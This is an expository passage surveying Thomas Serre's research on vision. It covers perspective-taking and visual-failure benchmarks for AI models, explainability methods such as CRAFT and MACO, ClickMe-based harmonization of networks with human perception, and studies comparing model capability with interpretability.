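Serre reviewed the successes and failures of deep networks in "Deep learning: The good, the bad, and the ugly", published in the *Annual Review of Vision Science* in 2019. He acknowledged large gains in machine vision but argued that it still fell short of human visual intelligence and that neuroscience could help close the gap.

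### Perspective taking and current models

One such gap was in seeing a scene from somebody else's position. For *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the lab built realistic three-dimensional scenes, each with a green camera and a red ball. One task was to judge which of the two was closer to the viewer, and another was to judge whether the ball would be visible from the camera. The team tested 33 people and 327 networks, and published the work at the ICLR conference in 2025.

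People were right about 75% of the time on distance and 87% on visibility. Many networks came close to people on distance, and three did better. On visibility, the best network was right 54% of the time, barely above guessing. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52% and Claude 3 scored 50%, although they had the same instructions and example images as the people.

The team trained some of the networks specifically on visibility, and several of them reached human level. It then gave these networks new scenes in which the camera and ball moved so that an object blocked the line of sight and later stopped blocking it. Their accuracy fell back to chance, probably because they had been relying on the size and position of the objects. People still scored 87%, though only three took this test.

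These results are poor evidence for feedback. Linsley and colleagues chose a simple form of perspective taking that people may manage with feedforward processing, because they expected it to suit the networks. The commercial models they tested are also now several generations old.

Current models answer most easy questions correctly but still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. One was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

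*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed answers from 24 models. Faulty perception caused 53% of the failures and faulty reasoning only 5%. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the image did not show. Line-of-sight errors, the subject of the 3D-PC, still appeared in questions about unusual viewpoints. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in skills ranging from reading text to tracking objects, using 2,876 questions that people find easy.

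Kelly and colleagues picked questions partly because a wrong answer would be surprising, so the error rates on them are a poor guide to performance in everyday use. The three benchmarks support Serre's long-standing view that models can score well on standard tests and still fail at basic visual tasks. They cannot show whether feedback would prevent those failures, because that would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without it.

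### From fossil leaves to monkeys

Serre has also applied his methods to other sciences. Peter Wilf, a paleobotanist at Pennsylvania State University, studies fossil leaves, which are common but hard to identify because botanists classify plants largely by their flowers and fruit. In "Computer vision cracks the leaf code" (2016), Wilf, Serre and their colleagues trained a program on several thousand images of modern leaves prepared to show their veins. The program identified the correct plant family far more often than chance. It also marked the parts of each leaf that most influenced the identification, which gave botanists new features to examine. In 2021, the group published a larger image collection that included fossils.

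Serre's work with David Sheinberg, a neuroscientist at Brown, relates more closely to recurrence. For "Monkeys engage in visual simulation to solve complex problems" (2024), the team had monkeys predict where a ball would land after falling through planks. The monkeys' behavior resembled that of a recurrent network that had come to simulate the ball's path. Brain scans also showed activity in motion-sensitive areas while nothing on the screen was moving. These results suggest that the monkeys were imagining the ball's fall.

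Serre works with David Borton, an engineer at Brown, on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. In 2022 they published a method that uses neural networks to choose stimulation settings quickly, and in 2026 they and other researchers published a study of people with spinal cord injuries.

### Predicting the brain and understanding it

In "From prediction to understanding: Will AI foundation models transform brain science?", a 2025 essay in the journal *Neuron*, Serre and Pavlick argue that predicting brain activity is not the same as explaining it. Foundation models are large networks that learn from huge amounts of mostly unlabeled data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Researchers now train them on brain recordings, and they often predict new recordings well. Serre and Pavlick welcome this, but a network could predict how a brain cell will respond to a photograph while computing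 the answer in a completely different way from the brain. To explain the response, researchers would have to connect the network's internal steps to mechanisms in the brain.

Pavlick was optimistic about practical uses in an interview for The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The article mentions analyzing brain scans and finding biological markers of depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A marker can help a doctor even if nobody knows why it works, so the essay's objection matters less for markers than for a theory of vision.

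Lepori and colleagues had already gone partly beyond prediction by changing a network's internal representation of sameness and checking whether its answer changed. Researchers can learn how the network works from this, but they would need evidence from brains to conclude that people do the same.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* also argues that prediction cannot replace explanation, though it is not a reply to the essay. It offers less hope for the remedy. Researchers can look for the small circuits inside a network that produce a given behavior, much as neuroscientists silence cells to learn what they do. But some results suggest that finding them may be too complex a problem to solve.

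## ANITI, from 2019: explaining vision models and aligning them with human perception

### The Toulouse chair

France created ANITI in 2019 as one of four institutes under its national AI strategy. According to ANITI (2025), the institute aims for AI that people can explain and rely on, with uses in aviation, manufacturing and the environment, and has support from companies such as Airbus and Thales. Gratton and Redon (2024), its scientific director and director of operations, reported about 300 team members and 19 research chairs. They planned a budget of €90 million, including €40 million they still aimed to raise from regional and industrial funders.

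The chair gave Serre a second research group. Its aim, according to ANITI, was to use neuroscience to develop a new generation of brain-inspired algorithms. In a 2019 talk at ANITI, *Can brain science help computer science and vice-versa?*, Serre suggested that engineers borrow attention, grouping and memory from the brain. Explainability became a main subject later, largely through Thomas Fel, a doctoral student in the chair from 2021 to 2024. SNCF, the French national railway company, sponsored his thesis, according to Serre Lab's *Thomas Fel*.

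Three other doctoral students worked in the chair. Mohit Vaishnav and Aimen Zerroug (both 2019–2022) studied visual reasoning and helped build a set of puzzles that combine simple visual rules. Mathieu Chalvidal (2020–2023) worked on networks that modify themselves as they run. Victor Boutin, a postdoctoral researcher from 2020 to 2022, compared how people and image-generating programs sketch new versions of something after seeing a single example.

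Chalvidal split his time between the chairs of Serre and Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist at the CNRS, France's national research organization. VanRullen and Serre shared a French-American grant from 2019 to 2022, according to ANITI. Julien Colin, who later ran most of the group's human studies, spent six months at ANITI and five at Brown before starting a doctorate in Spain under Serre and Nuria Oliver of ELLIS Alicante (dates from ELLIS Alicante's *Julien Colin*).

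The conflicting end dates for Serre's chair probably come from counting two chairs as one. He held his own chair from 2019 to 2023. ANITI then invited proposals for four-year chairs starting in 2024, and Serre became one of four principal investigators on a joint chair, named C3-PO in the group's 2023 project document. VanRullen leads it, and the other two are the linguist and philosopher Nicholas Asher and the roboticist Olivier Stasse. Brown's "2019–present" covers both periods, and the joint chair should run until about 2028.

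The joint chair draws on global workspace theory, the idea that specialized processes in the brain, such as vision and language, share information through a common workspace. The four researchers hope that a similar design will let AI systems learn from less data. Serre leads the part on perception, which compares systems with and without a workspace. Boutin, now at the CNRS, is a co-investigator. ANITI says the intended results include robots that understand simple orders in a factory.

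### Explaining what a network responds to

Most explanations of vision models are heat maps. Attribution methods produce these maps by marking the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. In 2022, Fel, Serre and 13 co-authors released Xplique, a free toolbox of explanation methods.

The group also tested whether such maps are useful to people. For "What I cannot predict, I do not understand" (2022), Colin, Fel, Rémi Cadène and Serre ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, counting an explanation as useful if it helped people predict what the model would do. Colin reports that usefulness varied widely between scenarios. Engineers often grade attribution methods by "faithfulness", or how accurately a map reflects the network's computation, but these grades did not predict which maps helped people.

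The maps tended to fail when the parts of the image that distinguished the categories looked alike. A heat map might highlight an animal's ear, for instance, without showing whether the network responded to its shape, color or fur. More accurate maps would not solve this problem, because they would still show only a location.

CRAFT, which Fel, Agustin Picard, Serre and others published in 2023, was their attempt to show what the network had detected as well as where. It works on one category at a time:

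1. **Record.** The network processes many image patches from the category. The researchers store its activity at one layer in a table, A, with a row for each patch and a column for each unit.

2. **Factor.** Non-negative matrix factorization finds two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

   A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity across units. Each row of U lists how strongly each concept is present in one patch. Suppose a patch produces the activity (4, 2, 6), and W contains the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The patch's row in U is then (2, 3), because its activity is 2 times the first concept plus 3 times the second. Neither U nor W can contain negative numbers, so concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them correspond to recognizable parts.

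3. **Score.** CRAFT varies the strengths of the concepts and measures the effect on the network's output, Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

   Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variation left in the output when every concept except i stays fixed. If that is 6 and the total variation is 10, the index is 0.6. The index includes any effect that concept i has in combination with others.

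4. **Locate.** CRAFT calculates how a small change in the image would alter each concept's strength. The strengths come out of an optimization, so there is no simple formula to differentiate, and CRAFT uses a technique called implicit differentiation instead. The result is a separate heat map for each concept.

5. **Split.** If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT repeats the factorization at an earlier layer to break it into simpler ones.

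In experiments, people who saw CRAFT's concepts predicted the model's decisions better than people who saw standard heat maps, according to Colin. The method does not name its concepts, so a person has to look at the patches and decide what they have in common.

A companion method, MACO, generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. Earlier methods of this kind produced noisy pictures, especially with large networks. MACO describes the picture as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave fixed, and adjusts only how the waves line up. People rely mainly on that alignment to recognize objects. Participants predicted a model's activity better with MACO's pictures than with those from earlier methods, including when the model was a vision transformer.

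### ClickMe and harmonization

CRAFT leaves the network unchanged, while Serre's other line of work tries to change networks so that they use the same visual information as people. He and his colleagues call this "alignment", which here means similarity to human perception, not giving AI human values.

The group first needed to know which parts of an image people find informative. Drew Linsley, Serre and others built ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a "student" network to recognize an object by highlighting the parts that identify it. The researchers collected maps of these parts for a large share of the images in ImageNet. Different players mostly highlighted the same parts, which helped other people recognize the objects more than parts that were merely eye-catching. In 2019, Linsley and colleagues used the maps to train a network's attention while it learned to name objects.

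Fel, Ivan Felipe Rodriguez, Linsley and Serre went further with harmonization in 2022, which trains the network's decisions themselves to depend on the parts that people choose:

1. The network classifies a training image.

2. The researchers compute how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's decision, and smooth the results into a map, M.

3. They compare M with the human map for the same image, H.

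4. Training adjusts the connections to reduce two errors together. In outline, the quantity to reduce is:

   L = E + λD(M, H)

Here E is the classification error, D is the mismatch between the maps, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts, with λ = 0 giving ordinary training. If λ is above 0, a network that correctly answers "fish" because of a watermark in the corner of the image still receives a penalty.

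In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) show heat maps from an ordinary vision transformer that relied on watermarks and backgrounds, and from a harmonized version that relied much more on the object. Harmonization kept networks accurate at their original task, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025).

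Training on ClickMe maps should make networks match those maps more closely, so two other results are more informative. Harmonized networks responded in a more human-like way to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. They also predicted recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys significantly better, although harmonization uses no brain data.

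### Why better AI stopped producing better models of vision

Harmonization addresses a problem the group had been measuring for several years. In 2013, Dan Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize objects also predicted the activity of cells in monkey inferotemporal cortex. For some years, more accurate networks made better predictions, so vision scientists could hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by improving their software.

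Linsley, Pinyuan Feng of Columbia University and Serre argue that this no longer works. In their article, which appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 after the 2025 preprint, they compare ImageNet accuracy with three measures of similarity to primate vision.

The first comes from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain. Networks improved as models of inferotemporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained roughly half of the variation in the responses of cells there. As accuracy rose further, the brain scores fell. The network at the turning point was recurrent.

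Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, often with few details of how it was made, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a standard software library. According to the article, 1% of these networks beat people on ImageNet, though Serre gave the figure as 4% in his 2025 talk. The team tested the networks against recordings from monkeys looking at different places in natural scenes. The trend reversed here too. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, predicted the cells' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

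The third measure is how closely a network matches the ClickMe maps. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks matched them best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched them much worse.

Linsley and colleagues also looked for design features that might explain the reversal. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data correlated with better predictions of brain activity. Among the more accurate ones, they found no such correlation for anything they examined, including size, depth and type. They suggest that large networks have learned visual strategies that are hard for a brain to use. This fits the ClickMe results, but it remains a hypothesis, because comparing existing networks cannot isolate the cause.

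The ClickMe evidence has two weaknesses. Players highlight what they believe is important, which may differ from what their visual system uses. Sabine Muzellec, Fel, Serre and others also reported in 2024 that filtering out high frequencies improves network maps of this kind, so noise in the maps could explain some of the apparent gap. The recordings from monkeys are stronger evidence because they do not depend on either kind of map.

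A more basic objection is that deep networks are the wrong kind of model. Jeffrey Bowers, who also questioned whether networks learn sameness, argued this with colleagues in "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision" (2022). Linsley and Serre replied in 2023 that the remedy was better training data and learning methods. The 2025 preprint offers harmonization as evidence, since the same kind of network becomes a better model of the brain when its training changes. This is a good answer to the claim that networks cannot be made more human-like. But harmonized networks copy people's choices about which parts of an image to rely on, so they don't explain why people came to rely on those parts.

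Linsley and colleagues want to answer that question by giving networks something closer to an infant's experience, such as moving scenes in which objects appear from many angles. They acknowledge that smaller attempts have had mixed results, but expect that larger ones may do better. Although Linsley and Serre had spent years designing recurrent networks, they and their colleagues suggest that this approach may work better than designing small recurrent networks by hand, partly because those are hard to scale up and partly because an ordinary network might learn the same strategies from the right data.

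Their evidence covers image networks up to about 2023, so whether the newest models continue the trend is a question for new measurements.

### Are capable or aligned models easier to understand?

In three studies in 2026, Colin, Oliver and Serre tested whether networks more closely aligned with human perception are also easier for people to understand. The studies rely on an earlier comparison with 481 participants, in which Colin and others found that single neurons are poor units for explaining a network because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Features extracted by dictionary methods, which describe the activity of many neurons as a combination of learned patterns, were easier to understand.

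In *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre compared three vision transformers. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are Meta's general-purpose networks, trained on unlabeled images. The third was a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments of which images look alike. After quality checks, the study had 119 participants. Each saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heat maps of where it occurred. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph.

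The scoring takes account of the fact that some features cover most of an image and are easy to hit. It ranks the heat at the clicked pixel against the rest of the image, giving a fraction p, and does the same for the average heat, giving p₀. A click at the average scores 0.5, and a hotter click scores:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If the average is hotter than 70% of pixels and the click is hotter than 85%, the score is 0.75.

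The median was 71.2% for DINOv2, 78.1% for DINOv3 and 86.8% for the aligned network. Only the aligned network differed significantly from the others. Its features covered smaller areas and depended less on context, which made them easier to find. But its accuracy on ImageNet was 77%, compared with 84% for the original. Only one aligned network was tested, so the result doesn't establish that alignment in general has this effect.

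*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, covered six networks and 377 participants. The team first checked an older test, in which people see images that activate a feature strongly or weakly and then choose which of two new images also activates it. When the team replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer. After correcting for this, the team found that the network with the lower published score was easier to understand.

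The new study used the clicking task and added a second, in which people described a feature in their own words. The team checked whether each description fitted the images and whether different people gave similar descriptions. The table shows the click scores, with accuracy and likeness to human judgments from Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

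| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Click score (%) | Broad similarity to human judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labeled images | 78.2 | 80.3 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 78.9 | 86 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabeled images | 84 | 71 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabeled images | 83.9 | 79.6 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 78.2 | 79.7 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 80 | 71.4 | 40.8 |

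ViT-B, trained with the older method of using labeled images, beat all four foundation models of similar size on both tasks. People's confidence seems to be a poor guide to how well they understand a network. They were most confident in describing DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last for clicking and for agreement between descriptions.

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because none of their correlations between the two was significant. But they tested only six networks, so this is weak evidence. The correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its objects) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible. The aligned DINOv2 also lost accuracy, which suggests a trade-off too.

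Networks whose features covered smaller areas had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91). Scores also tended to be higher for networks that more closely matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. That correlation was 0.84 on one set of judgments, but weaker and not significant on a second. Matching people's judgments about fine visual details did not predict the scores.

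This last result seems to contradict the study of DINOv2, where training on fine details helped. However, the six networks scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on that measure, a range that may be too narrow to reveal an effect, while the aligned DINOv2 reached 95.5%. The extra training also made DINOv2's features more local, which may be why it helped. The third study, a conference abstract with 228 participants, almost certainly reports the same clicks as the larger study, since its click scores and main test statistic match, so it does not settle the matter.

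Serre has connected this research to public trust in AI. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers have spent more than a decade improving explanation methods but have rarely asked whether the models themselves are becoming easier to understand. They want researchers to test this with the independent evaluators "on whom trust and certification depend", rather than with experts who may see what they already expect. The two clicking studies recruited only members of the public, online, so a test with professional evaluators would be new.
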